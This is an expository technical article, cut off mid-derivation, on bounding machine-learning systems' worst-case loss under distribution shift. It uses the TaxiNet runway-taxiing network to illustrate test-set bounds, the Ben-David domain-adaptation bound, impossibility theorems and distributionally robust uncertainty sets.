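# Bounding the worst-case loss of learned systems on inputs unlike their training data

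## Loss, shift and what "worst case" ranges over

A learned system is a program that developers train by showing it many inputs with the right answers and adjusting it until its own answers come close. Image classifiers, language models, and the perception software in cars and aircraft are all made in roughly this way. Developers usually judge such a system on examples they held back from training, which works well as long as the inputs in use resemble those examples. Often they do not, because lighting changes, sensors age, or people type things nobody anticipated, and a good test score then gives little idea of how badly the system can fail. Researchers in statistics, control engineering and machine learning have developed several ways to bound that failure, each of which holds only under its own conditions.

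### One system and its errors

TaxiNet is a Boeing prototype that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network takes each picture from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error (how many metres the plane is to the left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the plane and the line). A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the plane stay within 1.5 m of the line. The system is simple, Boeing did not intend to deploy it, and several research groups have published on its failures, which makes it a convenient example.

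Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is the plane's true offset and $f(x)$ is the network's estimate. The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad one output is for one input. It could be the size of the mistake in metres, or it could be 1 if the estimate is off by more than some threshold, such as half a metre, and 0 otherwise. Under this 0–1 loss, the largest possible value, $M$, is 1, and a mistake of 60 cm counts the same as one of 20 m. If the loss is in metres, $M$ exists only if we limit the offsets and the estimates, for instance to the width of the runway.

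Risk is the average loss over a distribution of inputs and right answers. The training distribution $P$ is the source of the examples seen in training, and the deployment distribution $Q$ is the source of those met in use, so there are two risks:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Developers can measure the first, but the second matters on the runway. Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a shift.

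The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives any probability. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the formal definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every open neighbourhood of it has positive probability. If all of TaxiNet's training pictures were taken between nine and noon, a picture taken after dark lies outside the support of $P$. The plane in that picture still has a true offset, but $P$ carries no information about it. Chen and Xia prove that if $Q$ reaches outside the support of $P$, the average over $Q$ of "the right answer according to $P$" can take any value. This is a problem for older theory, because several well-known bounds on $R_Q$ contain a term of this kind.

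An out-of-distribution input is one that $P$ makes very improbable or impossible. The category includes more than inputs outside the support of $P$, and it has no sharp boundary. Being out-of-distribution also differs from being outside the declared input domain, the range of conditions for which engineers specify and check a system (in vehicles and aircraft, the operational design domain). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, so nobody can assume that the safety guarantees hold for it. A rare European sign with only a handful of training images is more troubling, because it is inside the domain and the guarantees are supposed to cover it, yet the model may never have learned it.

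### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs and answers factors in two ways, $P(x)P(y\mid x)$ and $P(y)P(x\mid y)$. Holding one factor still while another moves gives the standard kinds of shift, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) writes out in these symbols:

- Covariate shift: $Q(x) \neq P(x)$ while $Q(y\mid x) = P(y\mid x)$. The inputs change and the right answer for each input does not. Hodge and colleagues give the case of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night.
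- Label shift, or prior probability shift: $Q(y) \neq P(y)$ while $Q(x\mid y) = P(x\mid y)$. A season of crosswinds pushes the plane far from the line more often, but a picture from three metres left looks just as it did before.
- Concept shift: $Q(y\mid x) \neq P(y\mid x)$ while $Q(x) = P(x)$. The right answers themselves change. If a technician remounts the camera half a metre further out on the wing, the same picture now corresponds to a different offset. (In practice the mix of pictures would change a little too.)

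The same change in conditions can be label shift alone or both label shift and covariate shift, depending on whether the inputs determine the labels. A blurred picture might be equally likely whether the plane is left or right of the line. If both positions are equally common in training, the chance that the plane in this picture is on the right is 1/2. If wind then makes the right-hand position four times as common as the left, that chance rises to 4/5. The distribution of $y$ given $x$ has changed, so this is not covariate shift. If every picture determined the position exactly, the same wind would produce both kinds of shift.

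Under covariate shift the old labelled examples are still correct, and an engineer can reuse them by giving more weight to the ones that resemble deployment. Under concept shift some of them are now wrong, and an engineer may not be able to tell from deployment pictures without their true offsets, because the pictures can look the same as before. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, calls the covariate-shift assumption very strong and untestable, and warns that it could lead to silent failures. But no useful bound is possible without some assumption of this sort.

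### Four questions with one name

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The average loss is 0.01 and the maximum loss is 1. The average can improve without changing the maximum. If the system made only one error, the average would fall to 0.0001, but the maximum would still be 1. "Worst case" can refer to this maximum, but people also use it for three other quantities.

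The simplest reading of "worst case" is the highest loss on any single input in some set, $\max_{x} \ell(f(x), y)$. For cameras, the set is often one picture with small changes to its pixels. Such changes can cause large changes in a network's output, and *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) shrinks runway images to 8 × 16 pixels partly to try to make a taxiing network less sensitive to them. The set can also consist of situations. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) finds starting positions from which TaxiNet's camera and controller take the plane off the runway. Part of the cause is the camera's position on the right wing, which gives a wider view of the runway when the plane starts left of the centreline than when it starts right of it.

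A different question is how large the loss can be under the worst distribution, $\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} R_Q(f)$, where the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the deployment distributions under consideration. This is still an average loss, taken under the least favourable distribution in the set. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator at times between 6 am and 6 pm. TaxiNet tracked the line in almost all late-morning runs and failed consistently in the early morning. If $\mathcal{U}$ contained a separate distribution for each hour of the day, the maximum would therefore be far worse than the all-day average. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every possible distribution, the worst one puts all its probability on the worst input, and the question becomes the same as the previous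 one.

Alternatively, one can ask how likely the loss is to exceed some threshold $t$, $\Pr(\ell > t)$. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, adds random noise to TaxiNet's images and starts the plane 5 m off the line, pointing 10 degrees away from it. It tests whether the plane has at least a 90% chance of being within 1 m of the line after 100 m of taxiing, and finds that it does not. A positive result would not have shown how far off the line the plane is in the remaining 10% of cases.

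Finally, "worst case" can mean the worst consequence in the world, which no loss on the network's output measures directly. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses a similar taxiing system in these terms. The event to avoid is a runway excursion, where the aircraft departs the side of the runway. The analysis assumes a speed of 25 knots, low visibility, a wet surface, dusk and no crosswind. The same error in metres might be harmless at walking pace on a dry runway in daylight.

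The simulations by Fremont and colleagues show that a system can violate an output requirement much more often than it causes a serious consequence. They started the plane up to 8 m off the centreline and up to 30 degrees askew, and required it to get within 1.5 m of the centreline inside ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. Over more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%, so most failing runs stayed on the runway. When the researchers gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, every failing case they retried met the requirement, so the network was at fault. They then retrained it on more varied simulated images. One retrained version left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, a fifteenfold reduction, but its rate of failure to meet the requirement fell only from about 45% to 17%. Tracking just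 one of these rates would have given a misleading idea of progress on the other.

Applied to the 10,000 decisions, and treating them as the whole of $P$, the different questions have these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Average loss under $P$ | 0.01 |
| Worst single input | 1 |
| Worst distribution, if no input may become more than ten times as likely | 0.10 |
| Probability of a loss above 0.5 | 0.01 |
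| Worst consequence | depends on what each error does to the aircraft |

The 0.10 comes from a $Q$ that makes each of the 100 failing inputs ten times as likely, so that they make up a tenth of all cases.

Taking a maximum over whatever one does not control is much older than machine learning. Around the middle of the twentieth century, the statistician Abraham Wald gave decision theory its maximin rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is the least bad. Robust optimisation, a discipline of its own since the 1970s, applies the rule to engineering and planning problems by accepting a design only if it meets its constraints for every value the uncertain parameters may take. A known drawback is that allowing for too large a set of values leaves either no acceptable design or a very poor one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought distributional shift into the study of AI accidents.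 It describes a model that learns from one distribution, $p_0$, and works on another, $p^*$, and sets two goals for the model, which are to perform well on $p^*$ often and to detect when it is performing badly. Its discussion of agents that learn by trial and error already lists worst-case performance and keeping the probability of very bad performance small as separate aims. A later survey, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), pairs particular causes of shift with particular safety problems.

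### Bounds and estimates

An error rate of 0.01 on 10,000 test examples estimates the risk with a standard error of about 0.001, and the true value may be higher or lower. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that about 2,500 test examples reduce the standard deviation of such an estimate to 0.01, and that halving it takes four times as many.

A bound is one-sided. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives the standard one for a test set. Fix the classifier before anyone looks at the test examples. Each example is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability $R_P$, so the number of errors $k$ in $m$ examples follows a binomial distribution. Now take the largest value of $R_P$ that would still produce $k$ or fewer errors with probability at least $\delta$. With probability at least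 $1-\delta$ over the draw of the test set, the true risk is no higher than that value. A looser version fits on one line:

$$R_P \le \frac{k}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 100 errors in 10,000 and $\delta = 0.05$ this gives 0.022, and the exact binomial calculation gives about 0.012.

A method is sound if its bound is never exceeded when its assumptions hold, except that a statistical bound may fail with probability at most $\delta$. Langford criticizes a common practice that is unsound in this sense. Many researchers report the mean error plus or minus two standard deviations, but for a classifier with no errors in 100 tests this gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the true error rate is certainly zero. The binomial upper bound for the same result, at $\delta = 0.05$, is about 0.03. A certificate is a computed upper bound together with the assumptions under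 which it holds. If those assumptions fail, the bound may be exceeded even though the method is sound.

Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, since a method that always returns $M$ is sound but useless. A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the largest possible loss, and bounds for neural networks were normally vacuous for a long time. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives one non-vacuous and one vacuous example, using bounds that add a penalty for the number of models to choose from. With 100 candidate classifiers, 1,000 examples and a best error rate of 0.26, the bound is 0.322. The second example is a small network with 100 hidden units and weights of plus or minus 1, which classifies 10,000 images of 100 × 100 pixels without error. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ such networks, and the tutorial puts the bound at 13.58, although its formula seems to give about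 5.9 with these numbers. Both values are vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) presents what its authors believed were the first explicit non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with random weights and millions of parameters. Bounds for large language models followed, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a good bound required compressing the model first. One of them therefore covers a 2-bit version of Llama 2, not the original. These are bounds on the risk under the training distribution.

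### Why a test-set guarantee lapses

Langford's bound assumes only that the examples are independent draws from the distribution in question, but nobody can verify this. Consecutive frames from a taxiing video fit the assumption poorly, since a thousand nearly identical pictures carry much less information than a thousand separate ones. After a shift, the bound loses its basis, because the argument counts heads from a coin with bias $R_P$, and that count contains no information about a coin with bias $R_Q$ unless something else connects the two.

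TaxiNet's tracking became erratic on clear afternoons, when the plane's own shadow moved across the camera image. When Fremont and colleagues switched shadows off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the test pictures contain the shadow and that the network errs on all of those and no others. As before, that gives 100 errors in 10,000 and a bound of about 0.012. If the airline then flies mostly in the afternoon and the shadow appears in 40% of pictures, the risk is 0.40, although the bound still holds for $P$. A test set a hundred times larger would tighten the bound towards 0.010, but the risk on the new flights would still be 0.40. A test set of 10,000 pictures without shadows would produce no errors and a bound of only 0.0003.

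The test-set bound gives no evidence about whether the risk under $Q$ is acceptable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes most learned systems as relying on an "extremely brittle implicit contract", which promises good performance only when the inputs in use follow exactly the same distribution as the training data. Real applications seldom meet that requirement, and engineers would struggle to confirm it if they did. The paper calls for weaker contracts that are easier to reason about, such as ones that require the two distributions to match only in the respects that a model specifies.

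## Why every bound needs an assumption

Every bound on loss for inputs unlike the training data needs an assumption. A short proof shows that, without one, no learning method can guarantee a low error rate in a region where it has no labelled examples, however much data it has from elsewhere.

### Two worlds with the same data

For example, a simplified TaxiNet might only decide whether the plane is left or right of the centreline. Its training pictures were all taken in the morning, but the airline uses it after dark.

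1. Two worlds are possible. Every morning picture has the same right answer in both, but every night picture that means "left" in world A means "right" in world B, and vice versa. (Perhaps the camera's night mode mirrors the image in one of them.)
2. The learner's data are the same in both worlds. This holds even if the data include night pictures, as long as nobody has recorded the plane's true position for them.
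3. A learner's output depends only on its data, so it returns the same classifier in both worlds.
4. There are only two answers, so for each night picture this classifier is right in one world and wrong in the other.
5. Its error rates on night pictures in the two worlds therefore sum to 1, and in one of the worlds the error rate is at least 1/2.

Tossing a coin for each picture gives an expected error rate of 1/2 in both worlds, so no learner has a better worst case than the coin. A million more morning pictures would not change this. A labelled night picture would rule out one of the two worlds, but the same argument would apply to two other worlds that agree on that picture and differ on all the other night pictures.

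Even if only a fifth of the pictures in use come from night flights, the overall risk is at least 0.10 in one of the worlds. The result can be worse when the network estimates the offset in metres. Suppose the plane in a night picture is 10 m to the left in world A and 10 m to the right in world B. Whatever the estimate, its errors in the two worlds sum to at least 20 m, so at least one of them is 10 m or more.

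Anyone who wants a bound has to reject one of these steps. Labelled examples from deployment would remove step 2, but developers often cannot get them in advance. Most methods instead reject step 1 by assuming something that excludes one of the worlds. Step 4 also fails for losses that do not depend on the right answer.

### The Ben-David bound

Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, present the best-known bound for a learner with labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. It comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and it covers two-class problems with the 0–1 loss. For every classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates,

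$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

An example from *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) illustrates these terms. The task is to predict heart disease from a patient's age and cholesterol level. The labelled patients come from a hospital in Budapest ($P$), and the classifier will be used at a hospital in Long Beach, California ($Q$), where patients' ages are distributed differently. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all classifiers that use a straight line on the plot of age against cholesterol to separate patients predicted to have heart disease from the rest.

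- $R_P(h)$ is the error rate in Budapest, which a test set can bound.
- The HΔH divergence measures how differently the two hospitals' patients fall on the chart, as far as straight lines can detect it. Any two lines $h$ and $h'$ disagree about some patients, and the divergence is twice the largest possible gap between the hospitals in the share of such patients: $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = 2\sup_{h,h'} |\Pr_P[h \neq h'] - \Pr_Q[h \neq h']|$. If some pair of lines disagrees about 20% of patients in Budapest and 60% in Long Beach, half the divergence is at least 0.4. Nobody needs a diagnosis to calculate this.
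- $\lambda$ is the lowest joint error that any single line achieves, $\min_{h} [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)]$. It is small if one line works well at both hospitals.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the line that achieves $\lambda$. If $h$ makes an error in Long Beach, then either $h^*$ makes the same error or the two disagree, so $R_Q(h) \le R_Q(h^*) + \Pr_Q[h \neq h^*]$. The disagreement rate in Long Beach exceeds the rate in Budapest by at most half the divergence. In Budapest, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_P[h \neq h^*] \le R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because $R_P(h^*) + R_Q(h^*) = \lambda$.

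The divergence is measurable in principle, but the result is often useless. An engineer estimates it by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, and has to add a term for sampling error. With $m$ inputs from each source, Redko and colleagues give this term as

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines on a chart. At $\delta = 0.05$ the term alone is about 0.32 with 10,000 patients from each hospital and 1.5 with 300, which is already vacuous. A richer class has a larger $v$, and it also separates the two sets more easily. If some pair of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagrees on every night picture and on no morning picture, half the divergence is 1, and the bound is vacuous however good the classifier is. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023),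 in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, describe such bounds as usually vacuous in real-world settings. Calculation is a further problem. According to Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, all known algorithms for computing such distances take exponential time, even for straight-line boundaries in many dimensions.

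More data and faster computers would help estimate the divergence but not $\lambda$, which contains $R_Q(h)$ and so depends on the right answers in deployment. Someone with enough diagnoses from Long Beach to estimate $\lambda$ well could usually test the classifier directly on those patients and would hardly need the bound. Other bounds have the same problem. In the summary by Redko and colleagues, 16 of 24 entries contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. Some of the others avoid such a term by adding a different condition, such as that the deployment inputs are a mixture of several known training distributions. Even under that condition, averaging the classifiers from the separate sources can give an error rate of 1/2 when each one is perfect on its own source.

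### The impossibility theorems

A cleverer learner might conceivably do without a small divergence or a small $\lambda$, especially if the right answer for each input never changes. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that it cannot. They consider any learner that receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$, in any numbers, and show that two combinations of assumptions are insufficient:

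- Covariate shift with a small divergence. However small the divergence has to be, there are distributions $P$ and $Q$ for which every learner has an error rate of at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/2, under some labelling that respects covariate shift.
- Covariate shift with a small $\lambda$. The same failure occurs.

A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are together sufficient, as the Ben-David bound shows, and the covariate shift assumption is then unnecessary. The probability of 1/2 in the theorems comes from the randomness of the samples. For every possible sample, the learner fails in at least one of two worlds, so in one of those worlds the samples on which it fails have a combined probability of at least 1/2.

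In their construction for a small divergence, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and each candidate classifier answers 1 for inputs below its threshold $t$ and 0 for the rest. The training inputs are the six odd multiples of 2/23, from 2/23 to 22/23. The deployment inputs are the six even multiples, from 0 to 20/23, so the two sets alternate along the line. Inputs within a set are equally likely, and every training label is 0. The deployment labels are all 1 in world A and all 0 in world B. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no input appears in both sets, so no input has two different labels.

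Two thresholds disagree only on the inputs between them. Since the sets alternate, any such interval contains at most one more input from one set than from the other, and half the divergence is therefore 1/6. Now take the classifier that always answers 0, which makes no training errors:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0 | 0 |
| Half the divergence | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| $\lambda$ | 5/6 | 0 |
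| Ben-David bound | 1 | 1/6 |
| Actual deployment error | 1 | 0 |

In world A, raising the threshold corrects the deployment answers one at a time, but each correction after the first adds a training error, so $\lambda$ cannot fall below 5/6. (Ben-David and colleagues give slightly different values for the divergence and $\lambda$; the ones here come from counting the twelve points.) The data determine the training error and the divergence, which are the same in both worlds, but not $\lambda$. With a thousand inputs of each kind, half the divergence would fall to 0.001, but $\lambda$ in world A would rise to 0.999. The classifier could still be wrong on every deployment input, even though the two sets of inputs would be almost indistinguishable to a threshold classifier.

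Here $P$ gives the deployment inputs no probability, but a little overlap would make hardly any difference in practice. If each of the six deployment inputs had a probability of one in a million under $P$, a training set of 10,000 examples would still contain none of them about 94% of the time. Real cameras present much the same problem, because they almost never take exactly the same picture twice. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, when possible inputs greatly outnumber the samples, any labelling of the two samples is consistent with covariate shift. Assuming covariate shift alone therefore gives no guarantee.

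A small $\lambda$ is also not enough without a small divergence. For example, suppose training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 again above 0.9. All deployment inputs lie above 0.9. Each learner picks a threshold and predicts 1 below it and 0 above it. An ordinary learner picks 0.7, which misclassifies only the last tenth of the training inputs. A learner that reweights the training examples to resemble deployment picks 1. If the deployment labels are all 1, the ordinary learner is always wrong and the reweighting learner is always right. If they are all 0, the reverse holds. A good joint classifier exists in both cases ($\lambda$ is 0.2 or 0.1), but we cannot tell from the data which learner to use. The all-0 case as described violates covariate shift, because the same inputs have label 1 in training. Ben-David and colleagues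 fix this by alternating the training and deployment inputs above 0.9.

Redko and colleagues describe another case, in which the learner can know every label and still fail because it does not know $Q$. Three equally common training inputs lie on a straight line with labels 1, 0 and 1, so a classifier with a single straight boundary must get at least one wrong. In deployment, only the middle input and one of the outer two occur, each half the time. A learner that has not seen any deployment inputs cannot tell which outer input it can safely get wrong, so in one of the two possible deployments its error rate is at least 1/2. A few unlabelled deployment inputs solve the problem here, but they are less effective in general. Ben-David and Urner (2012) find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the necessary sample can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under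 very strong assumptions about how $P$ and $Q$ are related.

Neither of two approaches to avoiding these results removes $\lambda$. The first is to train a network to represent training and deployment inputs alike, so that the divergence between the representations is small. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which this divergence and the training error are both small, but the classifier still fails. In the taxiing case, a network might represent night pictures from the left just like morning pictures from the right. The two sets of representations would then match perfectly even though every night answer was wrong. The second approach is to let the learner refuse to produce a classifier when the deployment inputs look too different from the training inputs. Klivans and colleagues require such a learner to produce a classifier when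 the two input distributions are the same, and prove that the error it can guarantee when it produces one is still at least proportional to $\lambda$.

### The objection that nature is not an adversary

The theorems rule out a guarantee, but they do not show that failure is likely. Real labels rarely alternate along a line, and planning as if they did seems too pessimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the true labelling is fixed, not chosen to maximise the trained classifier's errors. A classifier might have a low error rate in deployment under every reasonably simple labelling that roughly agrees with the training labels. In that case, they argue, it is more likely that its error is low than that the true labelling is very complicated. They use this idea to build a bound from unlabelled deployment data, and the bound held in nearly all of their tests on image benchmarks.

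This is a good reason to expect many classifiers to do better than the worst case, but it is also an assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge this, and call bounding error under shift "fundamentally impossible without assumptions". They assume that the true labelling is no worse for the classifier than the most damaging simple labelling their search finds. They also show that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound. So the theorem gives no reason to trust the bound on a new kind of shift beyond the reasons for trusting the assumption. Those reasons are its plausibility and its record on past shifts, and relying on that record means assuming that the next shift will resemble the earlier ones.

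The reason for the assumption no longer holds when an attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker who can query the classifier can search for pictures on which it fails and send only those. The true labelling is still fixed, but $Q$ now depends on the classifier. Success on natural shifts is weak evidence of success on a distribution built to cause errors.

A learned shortcut can cause the same trouble without an attacker. Suppose the runway was wet in every training picture taken from the left of the centreline and dry in all the others. The training procedure could then select a network that gets every training answer right from the wetness alone, and that network would fail on the first flight where the plane was to the right on a wet runway. Rosenfeld and Garg's search might not reveal the problem, because it is limited to simple labellings built from the network's own internal features.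 If those features leave out the position of the line, the true labelling may not be among the candidates. The few violations that Rosenfeld and Garg found all involved one type of learned representation, which suggests that the features matter a great deal.

The practical question is therefore which assumption to make. Ben-David and colleagues want one that an expert in the application can judge, that is mathematically precise, and that is sufficient for a guarantee. They had the impression that very few of the assumptions in use met all three requirements. Kouw and Loog review several assumptions that permit a bound. One is that the risk is small wherever the training data are uninformative, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also note that every classifier that adapts to deployment data fails on some problem.

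### Losses that do not need the right answer

The main exception is a loss that we can compute from the input and output without knowing the true answer. Such a loss has the form $s(x, f(x))$ instead of $\ell(f(x), y)$ and measures how far an output violates a specification. The loss is the same in two worlds with different $y$, so step 4 of the two-worlds argument fails.

Suppose a network sets the output of a generator that can produce at most 100 MW. The network's only input is the demand $x$ in megawatts, and after training it computes

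$$f(x) = 20 + 0.6\max(0,\, x - 50).$$

The loss here is the number of megawatts by which the setting exceeds 100. If demand can be anything from 0 to 180 MW, the highest setting is $20 + 0.6 \times 130 = 98$ MW, so the loss is zero everywhere in the range. If demand can reach 200 MW, the highest setting is 110 MW and the worst-case loss is exactly 10 MW. This result holds for every deployment distribution on that range, including one consisting only of demands that never occurred in training. Finding the maximum is much harder for the larger networks that engineers study for power grids, but it is still a calculation about a known function.

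This calculation needs no assumption about unseen labels, but it does assume that demand stays within the range, that the meter reports demand correctly, that the software in use computes the function the engineers analysed, and that the generator's real limit is 100 MW.

A more serious drawback is that checkable requirements often leave out what people care about most. A program can check that a language model's reply contains no banned words, but it cannot in general check that its medical advice is correct. For TaxiNet, engineers could try to prove that the estimated offset never exceeds the width of the runway, or that small changes to the pixels change the estimate only slightly. A network that always output "zero metres" would meet both requirements and be useless for steering. Checking that the estimate stays within half a metre of the true offset requires knowing the true offset,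 and Fremont and colleagues traced TaxiNet's failures to errors in this estimate.

When computing a loss requires the right answer, engineers can sometimes make the loss checkable by using a simulator. They set the plane's position before the program draws the picture, so the true offset is part of the input, and they can bound the error over a whole range of positions. But the bound applies only to simulated pictures. Extending it to the real runway requires assuming that the network makes similar errors on real pictures.

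## The worst distribution within a given distance

An engineer who does not know the right answers in deployment can still assume a limit on how far $Q$ is from $P$. The distributions within that limit form the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, and the worst-case risk is the largest $R_Q(f)$ over that set. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to make this risk small. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a 1958 paper on inventory management. Machine learning researchers adopted it much later.

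The two-worlds argument still applies to inputs that have no labelled examples, so the set of distributions has to limit how much such inputs can add to the risk. Sets of subpopulations exclude them. Hellinger balls allow them but limit their total probability, so the risk can stay below $M$ even if the system is wrong on every one of them. Wasserstein balls also allow them, with a limit on their probability that tightens as they get farther from familiar inputs, but bounds based on these balls usually assume that moving an input doesn't change its right answer.

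### Subpopulations

*Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2021) considers every group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training population. Formally, $Q$ is in the set if $P = aQ + (1-a)Q'$ for some other distribution $Q'$ and some $a \ge \alpha$. Equivalently, no input is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely under $Q$ as in training. The earlier example, in which no input could become more than ten times as likely, had $\alpha = 10\%$.

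With the 0–1 loss, the worst subpopulation contains as many of the errors as will fit. Suppose a system makes 500 errors on 10,000 test inputs, an error rate of 5%, and $\alpha$ is 20%. The smallest group allowed has 2,000 members, and if all 500 errors are in it, its error rate is 25%. In general the worst-case risk is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{R_P(f)}{\alpha}\right),$$

which reaches 1 once the group is small enough to consist entirely of errors.

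For other losses, the worst case is the average of the highest losses, taken over a share $\alpha$ of the inputs. Finance uses the same quantity to measure the risk of a portfolio, under the name conditional value-at-risk. Li and colleagues calculate it from the formula

$$\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\max(0,\, \ell - \eta)]\right\},$$

where the best $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst share $\alpha$ from the rest. In the example this threshold is 0, because 95% of the losses are 0, and the formula gives $0.05/0.2 = 0.25$ again.

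A group whose members have nothing in common except that the system fails on them may never occur in practice. Li and colleagues therefore let the engineer choose core attributes, $Z$, and consider only groups defined by those attributes. In an invented example, a taxiing network's test pictures come equally from five parts of the day, with error rates of 15%, 4%, 2%, 2% and 2%. The average is still 5%. If $Z$ is the part of the day, the worst fifth of the population is the first part, and the worst-case risk falls from 25% to 15%. This lower figure no longer covers a shift within a part of the day, such as more wet runways in the early morning.

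The attributes can also be continuous or numerous, so nobody has to list the groups in advance. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varied considerably across combinations of age and race, which looking at age and race separately did not show. Estimation is harder, however, because the data contain the loss for each patient but not the average loss for patients with the same attributes. The procedure splits the data in two, trains a second model on one half to predict the loss from $Z$, and averages the highest predicted losses on the other half. If the second model underestimates the loss for a small group with bad predictions, the estimate will be too low. The bounds that Li and colleagues prove on the estimation error contain a factor of $1/\alpha$, so small groups need much more data.

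A subpopulation bound does not cover new kinds of input. If every training picture was taken in the morning, no subpopulation contains a night picture, however small $\alpha$ is.

### Hellinger balls

The Hellinger distance compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same inputs and answers. When there are finitely many possibilities $z = (x,y)$, it is

$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_z \sqrt{P(z)\,Q(z)}}\,.$$

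The Hellinger distance between the training distribution $P$ and another distribution $Q$ is $H(P,Q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_x \sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}}$. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no input is possible under both. A Hellinger ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$ contains every $Q$ with $H(P,Q) \le \rho$. Suppose a share $\beta$ of deployment inputs comes from a new source whose inputs never occur under $P$, and the rest come from $P$. The sum is then $\sqrt{1-\beta}$, so the distance is $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-\beta}}$. A ball with this radius contains no distribution with a larger share of new inputs.

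Weber and colleagues bound the risk over the whole ball using only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the loss under $P$. Written with $\beta = 1-(1-\rho^2)^2$, which is the same $\beta$ as above, their bound is

$$\sup_{H(P,Q)\le\rho} R_Q(f) \le \mu + 2\sigma\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)} + \beta\left(M - \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{M-\mu}\right).$$

The bound holds up to a certain radius, where it reaches $M$ and becomes vacuous. Its derivation adapts a technique from quantum chemistry.

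1. Take the square root of every probability in $P$ and treat the results as the coordinates of a vector. The probabilities sum to 1, so the vector has length 1. Do the same for $Q$.
2. The inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, equals $1 - H(P,Q)^2$. A limit on the distance is therefore a limit on the angle between them.
3. Let $g = M - \ell$, and make a third vector by multiplying each coordinate of the $P$ vector by the value of $g$ there. Its inner product with the $P$ vector is the average of $g$ under $P$.
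4. Put all the inner products among the three vectors into a 3 × 3 matrix. The determinant of such a matrix, called a Gram matrix, is never negative, and this restricts the one unknown entry, the inner product of the $Q$ vector with the third vector, to an interval.
5. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts the lower end of that interval into a lower bound on the average of $g$ under $Q$. Subtracting from $M$ gives the upper bound on the average loss.

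Nothing in these steps depends on how the network works, which makes the method applicable to very large models and to losses that jump, such as the 0–1 loss. For the 0–1 loss with error rate $\epsilon$, the mean is $\epsilon$ and the variance is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, so the bound becomes

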